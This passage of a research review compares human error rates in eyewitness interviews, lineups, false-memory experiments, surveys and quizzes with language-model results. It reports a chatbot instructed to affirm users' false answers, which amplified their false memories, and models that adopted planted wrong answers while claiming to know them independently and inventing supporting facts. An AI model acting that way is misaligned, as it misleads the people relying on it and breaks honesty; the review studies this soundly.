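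Dando and Adam, by contrast, found that confidence did not predict accuracy. But they asked for overall ratings after each interview, which show only whether confident people are more accurate than hesitant ones. Koriat and Goldsmith asked about every answer, so they could see whether each person was more accurate on the answers they were more confident about. A person deciding which answers to withhold needs to know this, so a baseline should record confidence for each answer.

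The same model could explain the cognitive interview's mixed results. Horry and colleagues (2020) reviewed studies of a written version that witnesses complete on their own, and noted that it too tends to produce more correct and more incorrect details. They suggest that witnesses may lower their threshold for reporting and include details they would otherwise have withheld. If so, some of the extra false details come from a greater willingness to report rather than from worse memory.

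### When witnesses have to invent an answer

A forced guess is not a confabulation if the person knows it is a guess, but it may become one later. In *Memorial Consequences of Forced Confabulation* (1998), Jennifer Ackil and Maria Zaragoza investigated this by showing a film clip to schoolchildren and college students and then requiring them to answer questions about it, including some about things that had not happened. For example, a question might ask where a character was bleeding after a fall when the film showed no injury, so the participant would have to make up an answer.

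A week later, the researchers tested whether participants remembered these inventions as part of the film. People in every age group falsely recalled some of them, and the children did so more often than the college students. The participants had made up these details themselves and had been in a position to know it, whereas in experiments on planted misinformation someone else supplies the false detail.

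The result measures how easily a guess turns into a memory, not how often witnesses make spontaneous errors. Suppose a witness has to invent answers to four questions and later remembers one of them as real. The rate is 25% of forced inventions, but she might have invented nothing if the interviewer had accepted "I don't know". The result therefore should not be averaged with error rates from ordinary interviews.

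Forced questions can also contaminate later tests. Koriat and Goldsmith could give the forced test first because the free test followed immediately, and students changed only 1.1% of their answers between the two. With a filmed event and a week's delay, people might mistake some of their forced guesses for memories. A researcher who wants both forced and free accounts of the same event should use separate groups or collect the free accounts first.

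### Picking an innocent person from a lineup

Police lineups provide one of the few measures of false recognition by witnesses to real crimes. In the usual American version, the witness looks at photographs of one suspect and at least five fillers, people the police know to be innocent. The witness may pick someone or say the culprit is not there. Steblay and Wells (2020) explain in *Assessment of Bias in Police Lineups* that picking a filler is always an error, while picking the suspect may or may not be, because nobody knows for certain whether the suspect is guilty.

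In field studies that report the figure, between 20% and 24% of witnesses picked a filler, between 36% and 48% picked the suspect, and the rest picked nobody. Among witnesses who picked anyone, about a third chose a filler. As before, the 20% to 24% range measures errors per question asked, while the one-third figure measures errors per answer given. Both error rates are minimums, because some of the identified suspects were presumably innocent too.

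A lineup without the culprit resembles a question with a false premise, since any face the witness picks is wrong. In experiments with staged crimes, about half of the witnesses who saw such a lineup picked an innocent person. Because experimenters tend to design these events so that some witnesses succeed and others fail, this figure is not an estimate of how often witnesses in real investigations make the same mistake.

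There is little evidence from real investigations, and some of it comes from incomplete records. Steblay and Wells count only 11 published studies of lineup decisions by witnesses to serious crimes. They also cite a 2013 survey in which 37% of American police agencies admitted that they wrote no report when a witness did not identify the suspect. Researchers who search those agencies' files will miss many choices of fillers (the lineup members known to be innocent), so the error rate will look too low. Wells, Steblay and Dysart avoided this in a 2015 study of 494 lineups by having a computer record every response. The officers running the lineups did not know which person was the suspect.

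Unfair lineups can also hide errors. To test a lineup, researchers give the witness's description of the culprit to people who did not see the crime and ask them to guess which person is the suspect. In a fair lineup of six, about one in six should guess correctly. Steblay and Wells used this method on materials from five field studies and found that between 33% and 68% of lineups were biased toward the suspect, depending on the jurisdiction.

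If 30 witnesses each make a mistaken choice from a fair lineup in which the suspect is innocent, about 25 will pick a filler and five will pick the suspect. If the suspect stands out so much that half of them pick him, only 15 will pick a filler. The witnesses make 30 mistakes in both cases, but only the filler choices are certain to be errors. A low filler rate can therefore mean that witnesses remember well or that the police built a bad lineup.

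The error rate in lineups cannot be used to estimate errors in a spoken account, because a lineup tests whether a witness recognizes a face. A lineup also involves a single decision, whereas an interview produces dozens of details, many of them easy to get right.

### What an error rate per detail measures

The interview studies measure errors per detail volunteered about one witnessed event, usually a recent one. The 5–7% error rate in Diamond and colleagues' study comes from people who took part in an unusual event and then described it without leading questions or misinformation. Neuroskeptic suspects memory for dull events, such as breakfast on a particular day, would be much less reliable. The higher rates in interview experiments, around 10–18%, are mostly for films and staged events, and interviewers often press witnesses for more than they would have offered.

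Witnesses can also stay accurate by being vague. Someone who isn't sure whether the robber's jacket was black or brown can say that it was dark. Koriat and Goldsmith mention this as another way people control their accuracy, but their experiment didn't allow it because every correct answer was a single word or name. A quiz question about the year of a treaty also requires an exact answer. If people had to answer a fixed list of exact questions about the robbery film, including many they would never have raised themselves, their error rate would probably be higher than in an open interview. A researcher comparing that rate with a model's would also have to account for how many questions the people and the model each chose to answer.

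## How often suggestion and word lists produce false memories

Experiments designed to induce false memories produce much higher error rates than witness interviews that avoid suggestion, in one case above 80%. Someone could quote these figures to argue that people make things up as often as language models do, so it matters how the experimenters got them. Most of the experiments use one of three procedures: reading out lists of related words, asking misleading questions about an event, or telling people invented stories about their own childhoods.

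### Remembering a word that was not on the list

In the Deese–Roediger–McDermott (DRM) task, people hear a list of words that all relate to one missing word, called the critical lure. For example, one list includes bed, rest, tired, dream and snore but not "sleep", which many people later remember hearing.

Roediger and McDermott (1995), in *Creating False Memories*, first tested 36 students at Rice University on six lists of 12 words. Roediger read the words aloud, about one every 1.5 seconds, then gave the students two and a half minutes to write down the words they remembered and told them not to guess. On average they recalled 65% of the words, and for 40% of the lists they also wrote down the critical lure, a related word that was not on the list. In a second experiment, with 30 students and lists of 15 words, false recall rose to 55%. The students recalled only 47% of the words from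 the middle of each list, so they were at least as likely to recall the lure as a word from the middle.

The rates were higher still on recognition tests, in which the students saw a word and judged whether it had been on a list. In the first experiment they accepted 86% of the words they had heard, 84% of the critical lures and 2% of unrelated words. They were sure they had heard 58% of the lures. In the second experiment they accepted 81% of the lures if they had tried to recall the list first and 72% if they had done arithmetic instead, compared with 16% of the lures for lists they had never heard. For each word they accepted, they also said whether they remembered hearing it or only knew it had been on a list. After recalling a list, they claimed to remember hearing 72% of the lures they accepted.

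The 40% false recall rate in the first experiment covers only the critical lure, the one word per list that the experimenters had set up as a trap. For an average list, the students wrote down about 7.8 correct words and 0.4 critical lures, and on 14% of the lists they added some other wrong word. Assuming one such word each time, about 6% of the words they wrote were false. This rate of errors per answer is close to what Diamond and colleagues found when they interviewed people about an art tour.

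Roediger and McDermott also began with lists that were unusually likely to produce false memories. James Deese had tested 36 lists in 1959, and they chose six that had caused some of the most errors. Another of Deese's lists, made of words related to "butterfly", never led anyone to recall that word. False recall was most common for lists whose words tend to bring the missing word to mind, with a correlation of 0.87. Because lists differ this much, a rate from this task means little unless the lists are named. Stadler, Roediger and McDermott, in *Norms for word lists that create false memories*, later measured false recall and false recognition for 36 lists, so a researcher can look up how often each one produces errors.

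### Misleading questions after an event

In the 1970s the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus showed that the wording of a question can change what a witness reports. In her study with John Palmer, people watched a film of a car accident and then estimated the cars' speed. Their estimates differed depending on whether the question said the cars "contacted" each other or "collided". Psychologists use the term "misinformation effect" for cases where false details that people encounter after an event appear in their memory of it.

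Loftus also worked on an experiment with chatbots. Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, showed 200 people a silent security-camera video of a shop robbery. One group went straight to a memory test. The others first answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of them misleading. For example, one question mentioned where the robbers dropped off the car, although they had come on foot. Some people answered the questions in a written survey, some with a chatbot that followed a script, and some with a chatbot that ran on a language model and commented on their answers. Everyone took the memory test that day and again a week later.

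The table shows the share of the five key questions on which people gave a false answer. The effect size, calculated from the reported averages and standard deviations, is the difference between a group's average and that of the group without misleading questions, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

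| Questioning after the video | False answers, same day | Effect size, same day | False answers, a week later | Effect size, a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8% | – | 20.4% | – |
| Survey | 21.6% | 0.64 | 29.2% | 0.40 |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 0.73 | 28.4% | 0.34 |
| Language-model chatbot | 36.4% | 1.19 | 36.8% | 0.70 |

The survey's misleading questions doubled the rate of false answers on the same day. A week later, the group without misleading questions was also making more errors, and the gap between the groups had shrunk from about 11 points to 9. Comparing the survey group's result after a week with the other group's same-day result would put the effect at 18 points, about half of which would be due to the passage of time.

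The 36% for the language-model chatbot reflects its replies as well as its misleading questions. The researchers had instructed it to agree with each answer, so when someone accepted the nonexistent car, it replied that this was correct and that the camera had probably filmed the car. The exact figure, 36.4%, comes from an average of 1.82 false answers to five questions, although Chan and colleagues describe it in one passage as the share of users who were misled. The share who gave at least one false answer must be at least that high and is probably much higher.

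### Childhood events that never happened

In 1995 Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell gave 24 people descriptions of four events from their childhood. Three were real and supplied by an older relative, and the fourth, in which they got lost in a shopping mall, was invented. After a written survey and two interviews, six people (25%) reported a false memory of getting lost. Loftus and Pickrell said they could not estimate a general rate from this result and had shown only that such memories are possible.

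Murphy, Dawson and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Mall Again*, repeated the study in Ireland with 123 people. They used details from the relatives to make each story convincing. One participant read that at age five they had run ahead to the sweets aisle at Dunnes Stores in Charleville, lost their mother and cried until an elderly lady helped. In the interviews, the researchers encouraged people to keep trying, saying things like "Think about it a bit more, it might come back to you". They coded 35% of participants as having a false memory.

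The rate depends on what the coders accept as a memory. *A Mega-analysis of Memory Reports from Eight Peer-reviewed False Memory Implantation Studies* (Scoboria, Wade and colleagues, 2016) used trained raters to code the transcripts of 423 participants by the same rules. The invented events included a hot-air balloon ride and spilling punch on the bride's parents at a wedding. For a partial false memory, the person had to accept the event to a moderate degree, describe some mental image of it and add some detail of their own. A full false memory required more imagery and detail, and a robust one also required strong acceptance. The raters did not count anyone who said at the end that they had no memory of the event.

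By these rules, 30% of participants had a false memory, and another 23% accepted the event to some degree without seeming to remember it. The false memory rate was 46% in studies that included personal details, asked people to imagine the event and showed no faked photograph, compared with 26% in the others. Scoboria and colleagues caution that these studies also differed in other ways, so these three features may not explain the whole gap.

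The psychologists Chris Brewin and Bernice Andrews think such rates are too high. Their 2016 review of the same literature put the rate at no more than 15%. Scoboria and colleagues object that the two averaged results from very different conditions and then treated the average as a limit for real life. In *People Likely Aren’t as Susceptible to False Memories as Researchers Thought* (2025), Brewin and Andrews ask whether participants would agree that they had an actual memory, and not just a belief based on a relative's word, and whether some of the recollections could be true.

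Szojka (2025), in *Is It Time To Leave The Shopping Mall Behind*, notes that the 35% in the Irish study consists of 8% with full false memories and 27% with partial ones. Andrews and Brewin, in *Lost in the Mall?*, searched these people's transcripts for six core details of the invented story and found fewer than two on average. Twenty percent of those with full false memories and 58% of those with partial ones did not recall being lost. Excluding them leaves about 22 of the original 43 people, or 18% of all participants. Andrews and Brewin also judged that half of the reports might describe real experiences, and they put the final rate at 4%.

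| Participants | What counts as a false memory | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 423 people in eight studies | Robust only | 11% |
| 423 people in eight studies | Robust or full | 22% |
| 423 people in eight studies | Robust, full or partial | 30% |
| 423 people in eight studies | Any acceptance of the event, unless the person denied remembering it | 53% |
| 123 people in Ireland | Full only | 8% |
| 123 people in Ireland | Full or partial | 35% |
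| 123 people in Ireland | Full or partial, and the person recalls being lost | about 18% |
| 123 people in Ireland | Andrews and Brewin's final criteria | 4% |

The Irish study itself gives some support to the worry that some participants really had the suggested experience. Murphy and colleagues turned away 63 people, a third of those who started, because a relative said they might once have got lost while shopping. If the experience is that common, some of the remaining 123 may have had it without the relative knowing or remembering. A hot-air balloon ride is a safer event to suggest, because few parents would forget that their child had taken one.

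The dispute also matters outside psychology. Harvey Weinstein's defence team cited the 1995 study to cast doubt on his accusers' memories, according to Royal Holloway's *New research interrogates implanting and judgements of false memory* (2025). *Still Lost in the Mall*, a reply to the critique defending the replication, argues that false memories naturally contain fragments of real ones and that even a low rate can matter in practice. This is a fair point in court, where the question may be whether false memories can occur at all, but a human baseline requires an estimate of how often they occur.

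A confabulation rate from these studies should count only people who say they remember the event, since the others may only be believing a relative's account. In the pooled data, 98 of the 423 participants (23%) met the rules for at least a partial false memory and clearly stated that they remembered the event. Interviewers had spent a week or more encouraging participants to remember.

### Giving the word lists to language models

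Two research groups have tried the DRM task on language models and reached opposite conclusions. In *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025) tested six open models. The first message contained all the word lists, and each of the next 168 messages named one word. The model had to answer "Z" if the word was on a list and "M" if it was not. They repeated this with 30 versions of the prompt, which differed in wording, punctuation and spacing.

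Cao, Schooler and Zafarani mainly tested GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (2025). They told it to act as a participant in a memory experiment, gave it eight lists of 15 words and then asked about 48 words, half of which had been on the lists.

The table compares the models with the students in Roediger and McDermott's first experiment. The number before "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values a model learns in training.

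| Respondent | Critical lures accepted | Other words not on the lists accepted | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 84% | 2% | 82 |
| GPT-4.1 | 11% | 5% | 6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 20% | 0% | 20 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7% | 0% | 7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1% | 0% | 1 |
| Qwen2 7B | 32% | 33% | −1 |
| Qwen2 72B | 0% | 0% | 0 |

De Langis and colleagues conclude that larger models are not susceptible to false memories of this kind, whereas Cao and colleagues conclude that GPT-4.1 resembles people. But GPT-4.1 accepted only about one lure per test. Like people, it accepted lures more often than other unlisted words, but by only 6 points, compared with 82 for the students. Qwen2 7B accepted the most lures of any model, but the column for other words shows that it accepted unrelated words just as often, so its errors reflect indiscriminate answering rather than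 any special effect of the related words.

The human baseline in de Langis and colleagues' paper is unclear. In the main text, they report that people accept 70% of the lures, which makes them 30% accurate. In the appendix, they give human accuracy as 63%, citing the same 2017 study. The large models score above both figures, but a weaker model could score between them.

The two studies conflict on the effect of model size. De Langis and colleagues found errors mostly in small models, while Cao and colleagues found them in GPT-4.1 but not in two small models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. Chance could explain part of this difference, because Cao and colleagues ran each small model only once, with eight lures from the lists it had read. If Llama 3 8B had the same 7% error rate as its successor, Llama 3.1 8B, it would reject all eight lures more than half the time.

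The prompts may also have played a part. Across their five psychological tasks, de Langis and colleagues found that changing the prompt could reverse which of two models did better. GPT-4.1 was also told to play a participant in a memory experiment, so it may have imitated participants' mistakes. Other models may have avoided the lures because they recognized the lists, which psychologists have published many times. One of Roediger and McDermott's students noticed that the lists seemed designed to suggest a missing word, and she was the only one who never wrote down a lure. Neither group of researchers tested these explanations, but they could do so by writing new lists and by running the same models with and without the instruction to play a participant.

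### Why a list in the prompt is not a memory test

A language model can read the whole conversation as it answers, up to a limit called the context window, so when it judges whether "sleep" was on the list, it still has the list word for word. The students heard each word once and had to rely on memory. For an equivalent test, they would need to have the list on their desks, and they would then rarely accept "sleep".

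Another of de Langis and colleagues' tasks shows how large this advantage is. People can repeat about seven digits after a brief presentation, while all six models repeated 50 almost perfectly. De Langis and colleagues acknowledge that comparing people and models on memory is "inherently flawed". A low DRM rate for a model therefore does not show that it confabulates less than people do.

Models can still make mistakes about text in the context window. Cao and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a list of 980 statements that paired made-up objects with made-up locations, then asked which pairs it had seen. Each false pair combined an object and a location from different statements. The model recognized nearly all the true pairs, but it also accepted 17% of the false ones when the object and location had each appeared in only one statement, and 53% when each had appeared in 20. These errors are more like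 misreading a long, repetitive table than forgetting.

Knowledge from training is closer to human memory than text in a prompt is, because the original text is no longer available when the model answers. To run the DRM task this way, researchers would have to train a model on the word lists and then test it without them. Closed-book factual questions already work like this, so they are a better basis for comparison than word lists in a prompt.

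### When a model adopts a planted answer

The misinformation experiments have a rough equivalent for models. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked eight models 200 factual questions and supplied a false answer to each. In one version, the conversation already contained the model's own answer, and the user then claimed to have found a source that contradicted it. For example, after the model had named Gus Trikonis as a film's director, the user said that a source named David Nutter. In another version, the false answer was in a document, and the prompt told the model to use its own knowledge because the document might contain errors. In a third, the prompt told the model to answer only from the document.

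A model that adopts the false answer may be deferring to the user rather than confabulating. Jeripity Venkata therefore used a program to find responses in which the model also claimed to know the answer independently. Among responses that adopted the planted answer, the program flagged between 3.6% (DeepSeek R1) and 15.2% (Llama 4 Maverick). In one answer, Llama claimed to have found a village called The Hague in Douglas County, Nebraska, but no such village exists. In another, it confirmed that there was a platform game called "Load", which Jeripity Venkata also counts as an invention.

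These rates could be too high or too low. A manual check suggested that about 40% of the flagged cases were false alarms, which would bring Llama's rate down to about 9%. But roughly two thirds of the 2,263 responses must come from the version with an instruction to answer only from the document, and a model that follows this instruction is unlikely to say it already knew the answer. If all the flagged cases came from the other two versions, their average rate would be about 21% before removing false alarms, compared with 7% over all three.

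The models' explanations do little to show why they changed their answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 once accepted and once rejected the claim that Tsutomu Seki, a Japanese astronomer, was a politician, and both times it gave the same three facts about his astronomy and guitar teaching. To compare these results with a human rate, a researcher would also have to ask people about their sources. Someone who accepts the nonexistent getaway car could say whether they saw it in the video or only read about it in the question, and only the first answer would indicate a false memory.

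## How often people answer survey and quiz questions they cannot answer

In false memory experiments, researchers deliberately mislead people. Survey researchers have found that a plain question can be enough to make people answer as if they knew something, even when there is nothing to know. Quiz researchers have recorded how often people give a wrong answer when they could have said "I don't know". Surveys and quizzes are more like AI benchmarks than eyewitness interviews are, because everyone gets the same fixed questions.

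### Opinions about an invented law

According to the University of Cincinnati's *Vanity Fair* (2019), the public opinion researcher George Bishop once asked survey respondents whether the Public Affairs Act of 1975, which he had invented for the survey, should be repealed. A third of them gave a firm opinion. Bishop called these answers "pseudo-opinions" and attributed them to social pressure.

The share of people who gave an opinion in Bishop and colleagues' 1980 study depended heavily on how easy the interviewer made it to decline. When interviewers first asked whether people had an opinion on the issue, the share who gave one fell from a third to around one in ten. Another team found a similar drop when asking about real bills on monetary control and agricultural trade, which were so obscure that hardly anyone could have heard of them. The students in Koriat and Goldsmith's study also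 gave far fewer wrong answers when they could skip questions.

No answer about an invented law can be right, so errors per answer given is always 100%. Errors per question asked and errors per question not answered correctly both equal the share of people who answer. That share is therefore the only useful number from a survey that contains only invented topics. Here it is about 33% or about 10%, depending on the wording.

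These answers may or may not be confabulations. Someone who says "repeal it" has not stated that the act exists. The respondent may have assumed that an interviewer wouldn't ask about a fictional law, guessed from the name that it gave the government more power, and given a sincere opinion of that. To find out whether the respondent would confabulate, the interviewer would have to ask what the act does. A respondent who answered "It set up a new federal office" rather than "I don't like the sound of it" would be presenting a false statement as knowledge.

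The wording also affects which people look most prone to error. People with less education were more likely to give an opinion when interviewers didn't first ask whether they had one, but the difference between education groups almost disappeared when interviewers did ask. A researcher who left out that opening question might conclude that less educated people make more things up, when they may just find it harder to tell an interviewer that they don't know. *Fictitious issues revisited* (2010) later found that a significant minority of people still gave opinions of this kind, so the result is not limited to the 1970s.

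### Mixing real names with invented ones

A person may claim to know an invented product because the name sounds familiar or because they say yes to everything. A list of only invented items cannot distinguish between these reasons. Phillips and Clancy, who introduced the term "over-claiming" in 1972, used such a list in a consumer survey and added up how familiar people said they were with each item.

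In *The Over-Claiming Technique*, Paulhus, Harms and colleagues (2003) had people rate their familiarity with the 150 items of the Over-Claiming Questionnaire, from 0 ("never heard of it") to 6 ("know it very well"). The items fall into ten categories, including historical names, fine arts, physical sciences and consumer products. Each category has 12 real items and three plausible invented ones, called foils.

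The hit rate, H, is the share of real items that a person claims to know, and the false alarm rate, F, is the share of foils, or made-up items, that they claim to know. Signal detection theory, a method for analyzing yes-or-no decisions made under uncertainty, converts these rates into separate measures of knowledge and willingness to say yes.

The theory assumes that every item produces some feeling of familiarity, that real items produce a stronger feeling on average, and that a person says yes when the feeling passes a threshold. This is close to Koriat and Goldsmith's model, in which people give an answer only if they are confident enough. If the feelings follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with the same spread for real items and foils, two formulas follow:

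- Sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F). This is the distance between the average familiarity of real items and that of foils, in standard deviations. A person who cannot tell them apart scores 0.
- Bias: c = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2. This is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the two averages. A positive value means that the person is reluctant to say yes, and a negative value means the opposite.

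The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. For example, z(0.50) is 0, because half the curve lies below its middle, and z(0.80) is 0.84, because 80% of the curve lies below a point 0.84 standard deviations above the middle.

Suppose Anna claims 80% of the real items and 20% of the foils. Her d′ is 0.84 − (−0.84) = 1.68, and her c is 0. Ben claims 60% of the real items and 5% of the foils. Since z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.05) is −1.64, his d′ is 1.90 and his c is 0.70. Ben is slightly better than Anna at telling real items from invented ones, and much more cautious. Someone who looked only at false alarms would conclude that his memory was much better than hers, but most of the difference between them is caution.

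| Respondent | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.68 | 0 |
| Ben | 0.60 | 0.05 | 1.90 | 0.70 |
| Average of 137 students | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.41 |

The last row shows students at a Canadian university in Paulhus and colleagues' first study. Any rating above 0 counts as a claim, and d′ and c are calculated from the average rates. Paulhus and colleagues instead repeat the calculation for all six possible cutoffs on the rating scale and average the results. They also reverse the sign of c, so that a high score means a readiness to claim. A rating of 1 might mean only that a name seems faintly familiar, so the students' 25% false alarm rate may be less serious than it sounds.

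At these rates, an average student claimed to know about 53 of the 120 real items and seven or eight of the 30 foils, so about 12% of the items the student claimed to know did not exist. If the designers had made half of the list foils and the students had behaved the same way, the figure would have been 36%. The share of claims that are false therefore depends on the proportion of foils the designers choose. H and F do not, unless people notice how many items are fake and become more careful.

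### Why people claim to know invented things

Paulhus and colleagues believe the bias score measures self-enhancement, the tendency to present oneself too favorably. Students with higher bias scores also scored higher on a test of narcissism, and the people who met them weekly in discussion groups were more likely to rate them as boastful. The tendency seems fairly stable. In a preliminary study of 44 students, bias scores taken eight weeks apart had a correlation of 0.80, and those who overclaimed in one field also tended to overclaim in others.

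Instructions can change people's scores without changing what they know. In a study of 239 students, some read a warning that certain items did not exist, while others read that certain items were very difficult. Those who noticed the warning claimed to know less. In another study, 76 students answered one set of items honestly and then a second set while trying to make as good an impression as possible. They all knew that the list contained foils but claimed more the second time, so the extra claims were deliberate and not confabulations.

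That result shows that people can overclaim on purpose, but not that they usually do. In *Does the Over-Claiming Questionnaire measure over-claiming?*, Ludeke and Makransky compared what 704 adults said about their personality and ability with other evidence, such as ratings from people who knew them. They found minimal evidence that the questionnaire measures misrepresentation. If they are right, many false alarms may come from honest mistakes, such as confusing an invented name with a similar real one. That would make the questionnaire more useful for studying confabulation, since such a study is trying to count honest mistakes.

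*Vocabulary overclaiming* raises two other problems. The false alarm rate depends on the choice of foils, since people will more often claim to know a made-up name that closely resembles a real one. A claim to know a real item may also be false, because the questionnaire doesn't test whether the person knows anything about it. A student who ticks "Treaty of Westphalia" scores a hit even if the student thinks it ended the First World War. A follow-up question such as "What was it?" would solve the second problem but make the test longer.

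### A language model with a perfect score

Speed (2023), in *Assessing the nature of large language models*, gave the Over-Claiming Questionnaire twice to GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, to try to measure its hallucinations. GPT-3.5 got a perfect score both times, and Speed dropped the questionnaire from later rounds because it clearly would not detect hallucinations.

A perfect score also makes d′ impossible to calculate, since z(1) and z(0) are infinite. The usual remedy is to add half a response to each count and one to each total. With 120 hits out of 120, H becomes 120.5/121, and with no false alarms out of 30, F becomes 0.5/31. The resulting d′ is about 4.8, but this mostly reflects the length of the test. A perfect score on a test ten times as long would give a higher value.

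The result gives little information about how often GPT-3.5 made things up. Paulhus and colleagues had published the questionnaire twenty years earlier, with a sample page, so parts of it may have been in the model's training text. Speed did not consider this a major concern, because many of the tests in the study are hard to find. But even with new items, rating a name is easier than answering a question about it. Jung and Gonen's benchmark of invented items showed that a model can reject most invented terms when asked whether they exist and still explain many of them when asked what they mean. Bishop's respondents did not have to describe the Public Affairs Act either, so a human baseline for questions that ask for a description would need a new study.

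### Claims that official records can check

Researchers can check some survey answers about a respondent's own past against official records, and voting is the standard example. American states record who voted in each election, though not for whom, and researchers match survey respondents to these records. Respondents regularly report voting at higher rates than the records show.

The error rate again depends on the denominator. Suppose 100 people take a survey, and voting records show that 60 of them voted. All 60 say they voted, and so do 15 of the 40 who did not. Then 15% of all respondents made a false claim, 20% of those who said they had voted had not, and 37.5% of nonvoters claimed to have voted. The last figure corresponds to the false alarm rate for foils, because its denominator includes only people for whom "yes" is false.

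Some nonvoters lie and say they voted because they think good citizens vote. Others remember voting in a different election and mistake it for the one in question. In a 1999 study, Robert Belli and colleagues tested a question designed to reduce both problems. It encouraged people to think back carefully and offered less embarrassing ways to admit not voting, such as "I usually vote, but didn't this time". It produced fewer false claims of voting than the standard question. Because it changed both things at once, the overall reduction does not show how much of the overreporting came from embarrassment and how much from memory.

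Matthew Berent, Jon Krosnick and Arthur Lupia argued in 2016 that researchers fail to find some genuine voters in voter files, for example because of a misspelled name or a change of address, and then count their truthful answers as false. People who agree to take political surveys are also more likely to vote than people who don't, so a researcher who compares the survey with turnout in the whole population, instead of checking each respondent, will mistake this difference for misreporting.

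### People who answer without reading

Some people who give false answers in online surveys are clicking through to collect the payment, rather than misremembering or trying to look good. Pew Research Center estimated in *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents* (2020) that these people made up roughly 4–7% of respondents in polls open to volunteers, compared with about 1% in panels recruited through home addresses. Many of them gave positive answers whatever the question was.

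This habit matters a lot for rare or impossible claims. In a later Pew experiment, 12% of adults under 30 in a volunteer online poll said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. The true share is practically zero, and probably few of them had a false memory of naval training.

A small group of careless respondents can distort a test with invented items in the same way. Suppose attentive people claim to know 10% of the invented items, and 5% of the sample say yes to everything. The overall false alarm rate is then 0.95 × 10% + 5% = 14.5%, which is 45% higher than the rate among attentive people. So anyone who runs such a test online has to identify the careless respondents before calculating a rate. Bishop's survey is less likely to have had this problem, since people find it harder to ignore an interviewer than a web page.

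Careless answering, vanity and memory error have different signs. People who answer carelessly also give absurd answers to easy questions and finish quickly. Vanity should produce more false claims when the topic is prestigious or the answers are not anonymous, and fewer after a warning about foils. Memory errors should persist under all of these conditions, and the person should be able to say something about the supposed memory. These signs cannot prove the cause of a single answer, but a researcher who varies the instructions can estimate how much each cause contributes to the overall rate.

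### Quiz norms that record wrong answers

Psychologists who study memory often need questions of known difficulty. In 1980 Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens published norms for 300 general-knowledge questions, meaning the share of American college students who could answer each one. Tauber, Dunlosky and colleagues (2013) updated these norms in *General knowledge norms* and added a detailed list of the wrong answers people gave. The wrong answers are important for a human baseline because the share of correct answers alone does not show whether the other people guessed or declined to answer.

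The new norms come from 671 students at two American universities. Each student answered only half of the questions under a time limit, so each question has between 126 and 232 responses (Duñabeitia, Griffin and colleagues, 2016, *The Spanish General Knowledge Norms*). The students typed their answers from memory, as a model does on a closed-book benchmark.

Some of the errors were strange. Kent State University's *Kent State Research Shows Surprising Shifts in U.S. Knowledge* reports that 12% of respondents placed Mount Everest in the Appalachians and 7% called the fat layer on whales "flubber". According to Discover's *How USA General Knowledge Has Changed, 1980*, 30% thought Baghdad was the capital of Afghanistan, 21% thought Budapest was the capital of India, and 11% thought dynamite was named after a Mr Dynamite.

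Most of these mistakes are easy to explain. Baghdad and Kabul were both in the news because of American wars, and "flubber" is a film title that rhymes with "blubber". Many people also made the same mistake independently. When Duñabeitia and colleagues asked 294 Spanish students which country uses the yen, 134 correctly said Japan and 133 said China. These errors resemble the witness's black jacket more than Marcus's imaginary chicken, because people picked a real thing of the right kind. Mr Dynamite is an exception, though some students may have given that answer as a joke.

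### Three error rates from the quiz norms

Later versions of the norms give totals for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, which are enough to calculate all three error rates. Wertgen and Richter (2023), in *General knowledge norms*, translated the questions into German and added 57 about Germany and Europe. Their 512 participants, most of them students, received a total of 72,277 questions and got 26,639 right. Of the other 45,638, almost 36% were wrong answers and the rest were abstentions. That makes about 16,400 wrong answers, so the rates are:

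- Errors per question asked: 16,400 / 72,277 = 23%.
- Errors per answer given: 16,400 / (26,639 + 16,400) = 38%.
- Errors per question not answered correctly: 16,400 / 45,638 = 36%.

The table compares these with two other studies. Coane and Umanath (2021), in *A database of general knowledge question performance in older adults*, tested four groups of older Americans, with 55 to 67 people in each group, and gave each group a different set of questions from a pool of 421. Participants could answer, type "DK" for "don't know", or type "DR" for "don't remember". *Socially Shared Feelings of Imminent Recall* is a study of answers that people feel are on the tip of the tongue, and its row in the table covers the participants who worked alone.

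| Study | Right per 100 asked | Wrong per 100 asked | Not answered per 100 asked | Wrong per 100 answers given | Wrong per 100 not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wertgen and Richter | 37 | 23 | 40 | 38 | 36 |
| Coane and Umanath | 33 | 20 | 47 | 38 | 30 |
| *Socially Shared Feelings of Imminent Recall* | 65 | 6 | 29 | 8 | 17 |

In the first two studies, more than a third of the answers people chose to give were wrong. This is far above the 5–18% of details that were false in eyewitness interviews, even though people could decline to answer in both cases. Witnesses choose which details to mention, whereas quiz questions are chosen by the quiz setter. Many of the questions were also very hard, and about 39% of the German ones got almost no correct answers.

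Instructions probably also contributed. Coane and Umanath told people to do their best, not to leave blanks, and to type "DK" or "DR" if they could not answer. They did not penalize wrong answers. Duñabeitia and colleagues told their participants that they could guess. By contrast, Koriat and Goldsmith's students, who lost money for mistakes, got no more than about a quarter of their answers wrong. The questions differed, so the penalties may not explain the whole gap. But AA-Omniscience gives models clearer advice against guessing than these studies gave people.

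The third row shows how much a rate can change with the test. These people got 65% of the questions right, and only 8% of their answers were wrong. They could also report that an answer was on the tip of the tongue, which may have given them an alternative to guessing. A writer could cite the 6% in this row to present people as reliable, or the 38% in the others to present them as unreliable.

### How many wrong answers people actually believed

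A wrong answer in these studies may be a confabulation or a guess. Wertgen and Richter asked people how confident they were in each answer, from 0% to 100%. Average confidence was 61% in the laboratory and 67% online, and about 62% of all the answers given were right. On average, people judged the reliability of their answers fairly well.

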